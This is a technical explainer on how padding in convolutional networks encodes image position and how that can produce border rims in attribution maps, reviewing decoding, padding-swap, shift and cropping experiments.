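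The same paper also estimates, without training a readout, how many channels encode location. It measures how strongly each channel's values correlate between paired images that share only the location of an object. For a segmentation network on a black background, it attributes 15.2% of the channels to location with zero padding and 12.7% without padding. For a classifier, the figures are 12.7% and 12.1%. The paper treats only the relative sizes as meaningful, and the difference for the classifier is very small.

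### Position after global average pooling

Global average pooling discards the location of activity within each feature map, but the pattern of means across channels can still encode position. Suppose one channel responds to dogs only in the left half of the frame and another only in the right half. After pooling, a dog on the left gives the first channel a high mean and the second a low one, and a dog on the right does the reverse. A later layer can recover the dog's side by comparing the two means, provided the channels keep a fixed order.

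Islam, Kowal and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021). They placed a CIFAR-10 image in one cell of a black grid and trained the network to predict which cell contained it. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and the channel with the highest mean determined the prediction. In a second version, they randomly shuffled the channels after pooling, before a final linear layer. They also trained both versions to classify the object instead of its location. The table gives the accuracies with zero padding.

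| Grid | Location, normal | Location, shuffled | Object, normal | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 by 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 by 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

From this, Islam and colleagues conclude that decoding position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while decoding the object's class largely does not. The claim about position is convincing, but the contrast with class is less clear than the table suggests. After shuffling, the last layer can use only properties of the channels that do not depend on their order, such as their sum. A few such numbers can separate ten object classes more easily than 49 locations. The fairest comparison is the 3 by 3 grid, which has nine locations and ten classes. Shuffling lowered accuracy on that grid by 21 percentage points for location and 9 for objects.

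The experiment also doesn't isolate the role of zero padding, because the normal version reached 100% with reflect and replicate padding too. These networks had learned to find a patch on a black background, and Kayhan and van Gemert's corner experiment showed that a network can do this without relying on the values in the margin.

Frozen networks are more relevant to attribution because nobody has trained them to report location. Islam and colleagues therefore trained a 1 by 1 convolution followed by pooling on the features of two frozen ResNet-18 networks, one trained for ImageNet classification and one for segmentation. This readout recovered location from both networks, but the shuffled version could not. A linear layer after pooling would give the same result, so position information in a classifier's pooled features is available to the layer that computes the class scores.

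### Measuring the padding's effect without a readout

In *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022 preprint, published 2023), Lin, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the decoding results. For VGG-19 with zero padding, the readout scored 0.142 on the Gaussian map, with a standard deviation of 0.139 over five trained networks. Islam, Jia and Bruce had reported 0.814 for VGG16, which is a very large gap even though the networks and set-ups differ. The readout scored higher on untrained VGG-19 networks (0.518), although other measurements showed that training had strengthened the padding's effect.

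Lin and colleagues blame the method, since scores varied about as much when they retrained the readout on a single network, and some runs produced no valid score. They also object that the accuracy of a reconstructed map does not directly measure the strength of the position signal, and that an unpadded readout neglects the edge. They further criticise Kayhan and van Gemert's test of trained networks' behaviour because its black background happened to match the zero padding.

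The variation between runs may be avoidable. For a single linear layer and a squared error, the best weights can be calculated exactly, so different results from the same features suggest that iterative training stopped before reaching those weights. Calculating them directly would remove this source of variation, but it would not resolve the objections about what the score means.

Lin and colleagues' own measure needs no readout. It is the comparison mentioned earlier, between ordinary padding and real image content in the margin, which they ran on crops from 480 satellite images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The pattern at layer k is the average difference over the images n:

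PPPₖ = Eₙ |Fₖ(real margin) − Fₖ(padded margin)|

Here F is the feature map, and PPP stands for position-information pattern from padding. The pattern's strength is its average over all positions divided by the standard deviation of the features across positions. The table gives this ratio for ResNet-50, along with the readout's score on the same trained networks.

| Padding | Readout, Gaussian map | Pattern strength, untrained | Pattern strength, trained |
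|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.33 ± 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Circular | 0.18 ± 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Reflect | 0.29 ± 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Replicate | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.36 ± 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The readout scores are too variable to rank the paddings. The pattern strengths vary less, with standard deviations of only 0.02 or 0.03 in the trained networks, and they depend much more on training than on the choice of padding. Most of the increase in strength came within the first ten passes through the training data, and the pattern ended up strongest in the corners. Even random padding, which draws new values from the local range each time, produced a strong pattern. Lin and colleagues infer that networks build these patterns because the patterns help them learn.

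The measure does not fully support that inference. Lin and colleagues define the pattern as a component that does not depend on the image, but their formula averages absolute differences, which cannot cancel. If the padding raises a feature by 1 in half the images and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, yet the measured pattern is 1. A high value shows that the padding disturbs the features, but not that it does so consistently enough to indicate position. Training may only make features more sensitive to a wrong margin, which would also explain the result for random padding. Averaging the signed differences as well would help to distinguish a consistent pattern from greater sensitivity.

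This may also be why the measure shows a strong pattern for reflect padding even though the VGG-5 readout found almost no position information with it. Mirrored values can be wrong without showing where the border is. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing architectures or depths with the measure, because each network transforms the padding's effect differently. The two versions must also line up exactly, which requires a correction wherever layers with a stride of 2 pad unevenly.

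### Information the network may not use

A successful readout shows that position information is present in the features, but the network may not use it. Suppose one unit responds only at the left border and the final layer gives it a weight of zero. A readout can easily find the left border from this unit, even though the unit has no effect on the class score.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) examines DINOv3-B/16, an image encoder that is a transformer, not a convolutional network. A linear readout explained 88% of the variance in the positions of things in two sets of images. A copy of the encoder with random weights still reached 66% once the researchers tuned the readout's penalty on large weights separately for it. Because the random copy had learned nothing, much of what a readout finds may be a by-product of the architecture.

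A failed readout is not conclusive either, because the features may encode position in a form that a linear layer cannot extract, or the readout may not have finished training.

Showing that a network uses the position information in its features requires changing the network. Islam and colleagues looked for channels that encode position in DeepLabv3, a segmentation network, by mirroring street photographs and ranking the 2,048 channels by how much their pooled values changed. They then set the highest-ranked channels to zero. The network's overlap with the correct labels fell from 74.0% to 71.9% without the top 100 channels and to 64.7% without the top 500. It fell to 73.4% when they removed 100 random channels and to 70.5% when they removed 500.

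This suggests that the network relies on position, but the ranking may favour other channels too. Mirroring changes which way a car faces as well as where it is, and strongly active channels tend to show larger changes whatever they encode. To address the first problem, Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with mirrored kernels and found a similar pattern. Their separate rankings of channels that respond to pedestrians on the left or on the right provide a better comparison for the second. Removing the top ten left-hand channels lowered the overlap in the left half of the image by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the right-hand channels. Both sets came from the same kind of ranking, so high activity is a less likely explanation, though the effect is small.

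### Probes of newer encoders

A limited search for 2025 and 2026 studies that probe for position found some on vision transformers but none on a current convolutional encoder. Vision transformers usually receive the position of each image patch explicitly, so those results do not apply to zero padding.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) tested whether a linear readout could identify each patch's position among 196 possibilities. In a transformer trained with labels, the readout's accuracy was 100% on the features entering the first three blocks but fell to 8.1% by the last, whereas in VGG16 accuracy rose with depth. Setting 20 position features to zero early in the transformer reduced accuracy at that point to 21.5%, while removing 20 random features left it at 100%. This confirms that the position features carried the information the readout used, but the readout's accuracy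 is not evidence about the network's own predictions.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses readouts to check a method that separates position from content. The readout should recover patch positions from the original features but perform at chance on the content part alone. A similar check would suit convolutional networks, where photographs can provide position clues unrelated to padding.

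### Using the result with an attribution map

The readout should use the same layer as the attribution map. For Grad-CAM, this is usually the last convolutional layer, and a 1 by 1 readout fits its coarse grid well. Running the test on both photographs and noise images, and on the same architecture with random weights, helps.

If the readout fails on noise but succeeds on photographs, the position information probably comes from how the photographs are composed. A rim on the attribution map may then reflect real content, such as sky along the top. If several readouts fail on both, the rim is less likely to come from the network having learned to use position, although the path counts, the attribution method or real evidence at the edge could still produce it. If the readout succeeds on noise, the features carry position information independently of the scene, so the network could be using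 it. If it also succeeds with random weights, that would suggest the architecture provides much of this information without training.

It also matters where the readout makes errors. If it places cells accurately only near the edge of the frame, learned position is a plausible cause of a rim but a poor explanation for importance in the middle. If it is accurate across the whole frame, the network's use of position could affect the importance of an object anywhere. Lin and colleagues' pattern complements this test by showing which cells would have different features if the real scene continued beyond the frame. If the padding barely changes a bright cell, then padding at that layer is probably not the reason for the cell's importance.

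None of these comparisons shows that the class score depends on position. To test that, the experimenter has to alter the positional cue, for example by changing the padding, and check whether the prediction and the attribution map change.

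## Changing the padding and comparing the maps

Changing the padding alters the values that mark the border without changing the image. If the zeros cause a rim on an attribution map, the rim should weaken or change shape without them. The experimenter can change the padding in a trained network or train a new network with different padding.

### Swapping and retraining

Swapping the padding changes only that setting and keeps all the weights, so it takes almost no computing time. It tests how much one network's output and maps depend on the zeros. However, the network was not trained on the new border values, so its features may go wrong for reasons unrelated to position.

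In *Partial Convolution based Padding*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this mismatch can be. They trained five copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with zero padding and five with partial convolution padding, then ran each set with both kinds of padding.

| Trained with | Run with | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | Zero padding | 76.1% |
| Zero padding | Partial convolution | 59.8% |
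| Partial convolution | Partial convolution | 76.6% |
| Partial convolution | Zero padding | 75.9% |

The swap cost the zero-trained networks 16.4 percentage points and the others only 0.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that weights trained with zero padding are sensitive to changes of scale at the border, perhaps because training has adapted them to the zeros. But the two swaps are not equal and opposite. Partial convolution multiplies each sum, before adding the bias, by

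r = (cells in the kernel) / (kernel cells inside the image)

For a 3 by 3 kernel, r is 1.5 along a side and 2.25 in a corner. Adding this factor to a zero-trained network inflates its edge features, which can then drown out the object, and the inflation can build up from layer to layer. Removing the factor from the other network shrinks its edge features, so they only contribute less. The 16.4 points therefore don't measure how much the network relied on position.

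*Padding Aware Neurons* describes a similar problem with reflect padding. The researchers switched every convolutional layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 to reflect padding without further training. For each class, they summed the probabilities that the altered network gave it across the ImageNet validation images, then divided this total by the original network's. The totals changed more, proportionally, than when they switched only a few units, but there was no pattern in which classes gained or lost. They attribute the larger changes to noise from the unfamiliar inputs.

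Swapping the padding is most informative when accuracy barely changes. If accuracy collapses, the new map describes a damaged network, and the disappearance of a rim is only weak evidence that the padding caused it. Swapping the padding one stage at a time disrupts the network less and helps to locate the source of the rim. Recomputing the averages stored in the normalisation layers, with the weights fixed, may also reduce the mismatch between the network and the new padding.

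Retraining avoids the mismatch and tests whether a network that never had zeros at its border would still develop the rim. But the new network has different weights and may have learned different features, so its maps can differ for reasons unrelated to padding. Training several networks with each padding, from different random starting weights, shows how much the maps vary even when the padding is the same.

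Comparing results by region can reveal effects of padding that overall accuracy doesn't show. The ResNet-50 networks that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch averaged 76.1% accuracy with zero padding, 76.2% with reflect, 76.2% with replicate and 76.6% with partial convolution. The standard deviations were as high as 0.18 points, so reflect and replicate were indistinguishable from zero padding. Liu and colleagues also compared segmentation networks on street scenes cut into square tiles. Predictions overlapped with the correct labels 0.4 percentage points more with partial convolution than with zero padding, and the lead grew to 1.2 points when the central 77% of each tile was ignored.

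They also compared the activations of two VGG-19 networks on two photographs. The zero-padded network responded most strongly at the border. However, they chose the photographs from those that all five zero-padded ResNet-50 networks had misclassified and all five partial-convolution versions had classified correctly, so the comparison doesn't show how common such responses are.

For either form of the test, the experimenter should record the overall accuracy and, for each image, the predicted class, the score for one fixed class, the attribution map for that class and the map's border ratio. If the class is not fixed, a map may change simply because it was computed for a different class.

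### What else each padding changes

Some of the change in the border ratio can be predicted from the architecture alone. The table gives the predicted ratio for a 7 by 7 input and three 3 by 3 layers with equal weights. The figure for partial convolution includes its rescaling.

| Padding | Expected border ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Zero | 0.65 |
| Reflect | 0.67 |
| Partial convolution | 0.81 |
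| Replicate | 1.00 |
| Circular | 1.00 |

If switching from zero to replicate padding raised the ratio from 0.65 to 1.00 in this network, the path counts would explain the whole change. Each padding mode therefore needs its own baseline.

Reflect padding is convenient because its expected ratio is close to zero padding's, but it adds the bright band just inside the edge.

Replicate padding repeats the edge pixel, which matters most for wide kernels. With a kernel seven pixels wide and a stride of 1, the layer uses the edge pixel 10 times, the next two pixels 5 and 6 times, and interior pixels 7 times. A speck of dirt on the outermost row could therefore influence the output more than the same speck in the middle.

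With circular padding, an object that touches the left edge also affects features at the right edge, so a class activation map may show importance there even if that side of the picture is empty.

The decoding tests showed that partial convolution preserves the position cue, so if a rim remains in the map after a switch to partial convolution, the network may still be using position.

Removing the padding makes the feature maps smaller, which can affect performance more than the loss of the border cue. *Position, Padding and Predictions* shows this with VGG-11 networks that labelled every pixel of a canvas containing one small photograph. On a black canvas, removing the zero padding shrank the final map from 7 by 7 cells to 3 by 3, and the overlap with the correct labels fell from 64.1% to 9.2%. Enlarging the maps inside the unpadded network to keep the final map at 7 by 7 brought the overlap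 back to 61.9%, so the smaller maps caused nearly all of the drop on this canvas.

Learned padding adds parameters and makes the margin depend on training. *Padding Module* (Alrasheedi, Zhong and Huang, 2023) gives each channel a filter of three weights. The filter learns to predict the outermost row of a feature map from the row inside it, then predicts the padding from the outermost row. On CIFAR-10, the module raised VGG16's accuracy from 91.4% to 92.9% and ResNet50V2's from 94.6% to 95.1%, but it roughly doubled the training time.

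The module adds few extra weights, so they are probably a smaller problem for attribution than the way it handles gradients. The module discards the gradient that reaches the padded cells, even though their values now depend on real pixels. A gradient map calculated this way would omit part of the edge pixels' influence.

*Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding* (2023) trains the padding on the network's own task instead, so the padding could in principle learn to mark the border if that helped. In a segmentation comparison, one version had the best translation invariance and accuracy similar to zero padding. Reflect, replicate and circular padding tended to do poorly on both measures, so removing the zeros doesn't guarantee that a network ignores position.

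If a network performs worse with a different padding, it may have lost position information, or the new border values may be interfering with recognition. Giving the network position information in another way helps to distinguish these explanations. *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020) trained U-Nets with zero and reflection padding and tested them on degraded images. The reflection-padded network was less robust to every kind of degradation except Gaussian blur. When both networks received an explicit encoding of position, they were equally robust. This suggests that the reflection-padded network had mainly lacked position information.

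### A planted position cue

Kayhan and van Gemert designed an experiment, Red-Green, in which relying on position leads to wrong answers. Each image is a black square of 32 by 32 pixels containing a red block and a green block, each 4 by 4 pixels. The network has to decide which block is on the left, so vertical position is irrelevant. But in the 2,000 training images, the pairs with red on the left were always near the top, 8 pixels from it on average, and the pairs with green on the left were equally close to the bottom.

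The network had four convolutional layers, the last three with a stride of 2, followed by global max pooling. Kayhan and van Gemert tested it on images with the same arrangement and on copies with the vertical positions swapped. They repeated the experiment ten times with each kind of convolution.

| Convolution | Padding | Matching positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | None | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 0.2% ± 0.1 |
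| Same | Zero | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 8.4% ± 0.7 |
| Same | Circular | 73.7% ± 1.0 | 73.7% ± 1.0 |
| Full | Zero | 89.7% ± 0.5 | 89.7% ± 0.5 |

Guessing would give 50%. A network that used only vertical position would score 100% on the matching images and 0% on the swapped ones, where position always indicates the wrong class. The network with valid convolution came very close to these scores. The one with zero-padded same convolution also relied mostly on position, although it could have used colour order to solve the task.

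The networks with circular padding and full convolution scored the same in both tests, so position gave them no advantage. Their standard deviations also match, which suggests that they gave the same answer for each pair of blocks in both places. With strides of 2, exact agreement is guaranteed only if the blocks move by a multiple of the total stride, which is 8 pixels here. Results for other distances might have matched less closely.

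Circular padding made the colour task harder. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute its low score to the new content that wrapping introduces. Joining the left and right edges also makes the question ambiguous, because on a ring each block is to the left of the other. The network can then infer the order only from the difference between the two gaps separating the blocks.

### Why decoding studies seem to disagree

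Decoding studies appear to contradict these results, but both can be correct because the tasks, pooling and backgrounds differ. The decoding studies found the least position information in networks without padding, and Islam, Jia and Bruce's readout scored higher with two rings of zeros than with one. In Red-Green, networks with valid convolution relied on position most, while those with full convolution, which adds two rings for a 3 by 3 kernel, did not rely on it at all.

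A decoding readout estimates position from individual cells, which contain no border signal without padding. The Red-Green network instead classifies the whole image from the largest value in each feature map, so its result depends on which outputs the layers compute.

For example, valid convolution with the kernel (0, 0, 1) never copies the first two pixels of a row, so an object there doesn't contribute to the maximum, like the deleted pixel in the earlier zero-padding example. The pooled output can therefore depend on an object's position even though no single cell encodes that position.

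The black background also favours full convolution, which is exactly equivariant only over a background that stays at zero in every layer. On any other background, the added zeros create an edge that a network can use.

The kernel (−1, 1, 0), applied without flipping, subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel itself. The table gives the maximum output of full convolution with this kernel for a row of seven pixels in which one pixel, the object, is brighter than the rest by 1.

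| Position of the object | Background 0, object 1 | Background 1, object 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Right end | 1 | 1 |

On the black background, the maximum is the same wherever the object is. On the grey background, an object at the left end sits directly against the padding and produces a larger step, so its position can be read from the maximum even after pooling. In a deeper network, the border pattern spreads inwards, so the object no longer has to touch the edge for this to happen.

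A Red-Green network with full convolution could therefore probably learn to use position if its training images were grey, since using position helps so much on the training data. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would only require changing the background colour. Kayhan and van Gemert did test full convolution on shifted ImageNet photographs and found a small improvement. ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of a photograph the same class in 91.4% of cases with full convolution and 90.2% with same convolution, although strides limit the agreement in both versions.

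*Position, Padding and Predictions* gives more direct evidence that the background matters. ResNet-18 networks classified a CIFAR-10 image placed anywhere on a 13 by 13 grid. With zero padding, accuracy was 81.7% on a black canvas and 79.7% on a white one. Without padding, it was 78.8% on black but 24.9% on white. The paper explains that a black canvas surrounds the image with zeros, much as padding would.

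Contrast may also affect the comparison. The researchers normalised the image but not the canvas. If they subtracted the average colour, as is usual, the zeros of the "black" canvas match the average colour of the images. The white canvas contrasts more with the images, which could make recognition harder regardless of position.

Full convolution's success in Red-Green may depend on the black background, so it is not a reason to expect full convolution to remove a rim from a photograph's attribution map.

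### Padding, attacks and LayerCAM

In *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) trained ten ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four types of padding (zero, reflect, replicate and circular). With 3 by 3 kernels, the average accuracies were all between 90.1% and 90.3%. To produce the maps, they applied adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and averaged the size of the changes at each pixel over all successful attacks.

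The location of the changes depended on how the attack was limited. When the limit applied to the total size of the change (its L2 norm), the changes were mostly in the centre, where CIFAR-10 objects usually are. When it applied to each pixel separately, the changes were spread more evenly but were unusually large or small in or near the outermost pixels.

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute these border anomalies to padding. Their results don't show that zeros in particular are the cause, because the distributions had similar shapes with all four paddings in most tests. The main exception was a gradient-based attack with a limit on the total change, which altered the border more in networks with reflect or replicate padding. They expected the anomalies to disappear in networks without padding, but they report only accuracy for those networks.

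The attack method probably matters too. The gradient-based attack tended to make larger changes at the border when the limit applied to each pixel, while Square, a random-search attack that alters randomly placed square patches, made smaller ones in the same networks. If every patch has to fit inside the image, edge pixels receive fewer changes, for the same reason that random masking shows them less often.

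The changes also increased towards the bottom of the image. The content of the photographs is a more plausible cause of this than uneven padding. In these networks, uneven padding should also have produced a difference between left and right, but the horizontal distribution was more symmetric.

Gavrikov and Keuper also calculated LayerCAM maps before and after successful attacks that limited the change at each pixel. They subtracted the clean map from the attacked one and averaged the differences. With zero padding, importance moved towards the centre under both weak and strong attacks. With reflect and replicate padding, weak attacks moved some importance towards the centre and some towards the border, and strong attacks moved it entirely to the border. With circular padding, strong attacks caused a weaker shift to the border.

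These results show that networks with nearly equal accuracy can respond differently at the border, but they don't show which padding produces the stronger rim on an ordinary image. Taking the difference between attacked and clean maps removes any rim that both share. The maps also explain the predicted class, which a successful attack changes, so some of the shift may reflect the new class. Comparing the clean maps of the four kinds of network for the correct class would have tested padding's effect on attribution more directly.

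Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the comparison with networks whose training included attacked images. Importance then moved towards the edges with every type of padding, most strongly with circular padding. The effect of padding on the maps therefore depends on how the network was trained. The experiments covered only one architecture and one dataset of mostly centred objects. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of clean attribution maps across paddings for a convolutional classifier from 2025 or 2026.

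### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A zero-padded classifier has 76% accuracy, and its gradient maps, summed into 7 by 7 cells, have a bright rim. The experimenter replaces the zero padding with reflect padding and recalculates the maps for the same images and classes. The table shows the average absolute attribution in the outer ring (24 cells), the central 3 by 3 cells and the 16 cells between them, and gives four possible outcomes of the change.

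| Version | Outer ring | Between | Centre | Border ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 62 | 23 | 15 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Outcome A | 26 | 23 | 15 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Outcome B | 60 | 23 | 15 | 1.25 | 75% |
| Outcome C | 62 | 55 | 35 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Outcome D | 95 | 23 | 15 | 1.46 | 73% |

The centre serves as a control because a change confined to the border should leave it largely unchanged. The experimenter should compare both the total importance in the centre and its pattern, since importance can move between cells without changing the total.

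In outcome A, the ring loses more than half its attribution while the centre and the accuracy barely change. The zeros then probably caused most of the rim, but the swap doesn't show whether the network used them as a position cue or whether they only produced strong edge features. If networks retrained with reflect padding also lack the rim, the result is less likely to be a side effect of the mismatch.

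In outcome B, almost nothing changes, so the rim doesn't depend much on whether the padding uses zeros or mirrored values. The rim could come from real evidence near the edge, from the attribution method or from a border signal that both paddings provide. Moving the picture content would be a better next test than trying a third padding.

Outcome C has the same border ratio as outcome A, but here the ring's attribution is unchanged and its share has fallen because attribution has risen everywhere else. Accuracy has also dropped by 18 points, so the swap has disturbed the whole network. This result is weak evidence about the original rim, and retraining would be more informative.

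In outcome D, attribution grows at the rim and stays the same at the centre. The mirrored content may have created new features at the edge, or the network may be reacting to values it has never seen there. Retraining with reflect padding helps separate these explanations, because the extra attribution should persist only if the first is correct. Another useful check is whether the extra attribution lies just inside the edge, where reflect padding adds paths.

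The central control works best when the padding cannot affect the centre. In super-resolution experiments, *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) found that cropping the output to its centre evened out the differences in error between padding methods. In a deep classifier, the border can affect every cell of the last feature map, so a change in the centre may be a real effect of the padding rather than damage. If the centre changes but accuracy does not, the network may have been using distance from the border to interpret objects in the middle of the picture.

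## Shifting, cropping and reframing the image

Shifting the image within its frame tests whether importance belongs to the content or to the border, without changing the network. The test takes only a few extra runs, but the result also depends on how far the image moves and what fills the space it leaves.

### Running the shift test

The cleanest way to move the content is to cut two overlapping windows from a photograph larger than the network's input. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has room for two windows of 224 by 224 pixels that lie 32 pixels apart. Everything in the scene then sits 32 pixels further right in one window than in the other, and real scenery fills both. The experimenter computes an attribution map for each window, always for the same class, and compares the maps in two ways:

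Aligned to the frame: A₀(p) with Aₛ(p)

Aligned to the content: A₀(p) with Aₛ(p + s)

Here A₀ is the map before the move, Aₛ is the map after the content has moved by s, and p is a location. The content alignment covers only locations that stay inside the frame.

The table shows an invented map of nine cells, with an object in cells 4 and 5 and a bright left end. The content then moves two cells to the right. The last two columns give the correlation between the old and new maps.

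| Outcome | Map | Aligned to the frame | Aligned to the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 6 1 1 4 5 1 1 1 1 | | |
| Bright end stays at the frame | 6 1 1 1 1 4 5 1 1 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Bright end moves with the content | 1 1 6 1 1 4 5 1 1 | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| Bright end disappears | 1 1 1 1 1 4 5 1 1 | −0.36 | 0.56 |

Aligning the maps by content gives the higher correlation in all three cases, even when the bright end stays in the frame, because the object moves each time. That correlation is 0.56 whether the bright end stays or disappears, since the first two cells of the new map have no counterpart in the old one. A correlation over the whole map is therefore a poor guide to what happens at the rim.

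It is better to check two scores after the move, one for the edge cell and one for the content that used to be there. If the edge cell scores 6 and the old content scores 1, the importance is border-driven, and if the scores are reversed, it is content-driven. If both score 1, the importance probably depended on having that content in that position, as with a blue patch that counts as sky only near the top of an image. If both score 6, the border and the content may both have contributed to the original importance, or the new content at the edge may be important too.

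A border-driven result doesn't show whether the architecture, the attribution method or learned position is responsible. Reaching that result also requires the content at the edge to have changed. If a landscape moves sideways, the sky still runs along the top, so a bright top edge in the attribution map will stay there even if the network is using the sky as evidence. Moving the landscape upwards until the sky leaves the frame would be more informative. Averaging over many different photographs also helps. The four directions need separate tests, since uneven padding can make opposite sides behave differently.

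### How far to move the picture

The distance of the shift should be a multiple of the network's total stride, the product of the strides of all its layers. For a ResNet this is 32 pixels, so a move of 32 pixels shifts the last feature map by exactly one cell, apart from the effects of the border and the new scenery. Smaller moves change which pixels the layers combine. For example, max pooling over pairs of pixels with a stride of 2 groups each pixel with a different neighbour after a move of one pixel.

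| Move | Row | After pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.25 |
| One pixel | 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0.50 |
| Two pixels | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.25 |

Moving the object by one pixel doubles the average, although the object is far from the border and there is no padding. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found this kind of periodic sensitivity to shifts in VGG-based networks that end in global average pooling. This pooling greatly reduced the effect of shifts, but the periodic pattern remained, particularly at higher resolutions.

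Kayhan and van Gemert measured the effects of strides and borders together. They trained four ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and moved each test image diagonally, one pixel at a time, up to 64 pixels. The table shows how often a network gave the same class to two randomly chosen shifts of an image. A BlurPool layer reduces the effect of strides by blurring feature maps slightly before shrinking them.

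| Network | Same convolution | Full convolution | Same with BlurPool | Full with BlurPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.43% | 88.38% | 88.32% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.62% | 90.12% | 89.21% | 91.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.21% | 91.36% | 91.68% | 92.75% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.76% | 91.71% | 92.36% | 92.86% |

The two changes help by similar amounts, and combining them gives nearly the sum of their separate gains. In ResNet-18, full convolution adds 1.95 points, BlurPool adds 1.89, and the two together add 3.60. This suggests that borders and strides are largely separate sources of inconsistency. But full convolution also enlarges the feature maps, so its gain may not come only from the border. Accuracy averaged over all the shifts rose too, by 3.6 points in ResNet-34 but by only 0.8 in ResNet-101. Kayhan and van Gemert suggest that the deepest network gains least because its many filters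 can learn an object's appearance in many locations.

Even the best version changed its answer for about 7% of pairs. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because at 224 by 224 pixels the smallest and largest shifts share only about half of the picture. As in a padding comparison, the experimenter should therefore record the class score with each map and distrust any comparison where the score has dropped sharply.

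### Filling the gap

If a photograph has no spare pixels beyond the frame, shifting it leaves an empty strip that the experimenter must fill. Filling the strip with a constant colour can make a rim caused by the border look as if the image content caused it. Suppose a row of seven ones moves two places to the right and zeros fill the gap, giving 0 0 1 1 1 1 1. A zero-padded layer with a kernel of three ones turns the original row into 2 3 3 3 3 3 2 and the shifted row into 0 1 2 3 3 3 2. The output at the picture's leftmost pixel is 2 both times, so the dim edge moves with the picture, even though only the neighbouring zeros make it dim. In a deeper network with biases, the strip no longer matches the padding after the first layer, so one rim may appear where the strip meets the picture and another at the frame.

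The canvas experiment in *Position, Padding and Predictions* placed CIFAR-10 images on a plain grid. The effect of the grid's colour depends on the grid's size. The researchers trained a separate ResNet-18 for each combination of grid size, colour and padding, then tested every image in every cell. The table gives the classification accuracy in per cent.

| Canvas | Padding | 3 by 3 | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 | 11 by 11 | 13 by 13 |
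|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Zero | 82.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Black | None | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| Mean colour | Zero | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Mean colour | None | 82.9 | 82.1 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 64.5 | 48.7 |
| White | Zero | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 79.7 |
| White | None | 82.1 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 24.9 |

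On small grids, the canvas colour makes almost no difference to accuracy. As the grid grows, the accuracy of networks without padding falls steeply on a white canvas but only slightly on a black one. According to *Position, Padding and Predictions*, canvases that aren't black produce noisy activations where the picture meets the background. The unpadded networks did substantially worse than the padded ones, even in the middle of the canvas.

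Black, rather than the mean colour, was the neutral background, because the researchers had not normalised the canvas. The network received the mean colour as about 0.47, while the pictures averaged roughly zero. Accuracy at 13 by 13 falls as the canvas value rises from 0 to 0.47 to 1. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.9% between two of the mean-colour grids, which suggests that single figures are not very precise, but the overall trend is too large to be chance.

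For a shift test, the fill's value after normalisation matters more than its colour name. As with occlusion patches, it makes sense to try one fill that merges with the padding and one that contrasts with it. If the importance at the seam changes a lot between them, the fill causes at least part of it. The padded networks in the canvas experiment lost at most 2.7 points on the largest grid, but they had trained on the same canvas. A network that has never seen a coloured strip may react more strongly.

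### Cropping the image or the feature map

Cropping moves the image border without moving the content. If the border causes a rim in the attribution map, the rim should reappear at the new edge, in an area that didn't stand out before the crop. If the rim comes from real evidence at the old edge, it should disappear when the crop removes that evidence.

Cropping the feature map is not equivalent to cropping the image, because the remaining cells still carry the influence of the old border. After three zero-padded layers, each with a kernel of three ones, a row of seven ones becomes 13 22 26 27 26 22 13. Removing one cell from each end of this output leaves 22 26 27 26 22. Removing one pixel from each end of the image and running the layers again gives 13 22 25 22 13, because the zero padding now lowers the values near the new ends.

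Kayhan and van Gemert point out that object detectors differ in the same way. R-CNN cuts a region out of the image before the convolutional network runs, while its successor Faster R-CNN cuts the region out of the feature map, so its features can include the region's position in the whole image. Computing a region's features both ways shows how much they depend on what lies outside the region, but the difference comes from the surrounding scene as well as the border.

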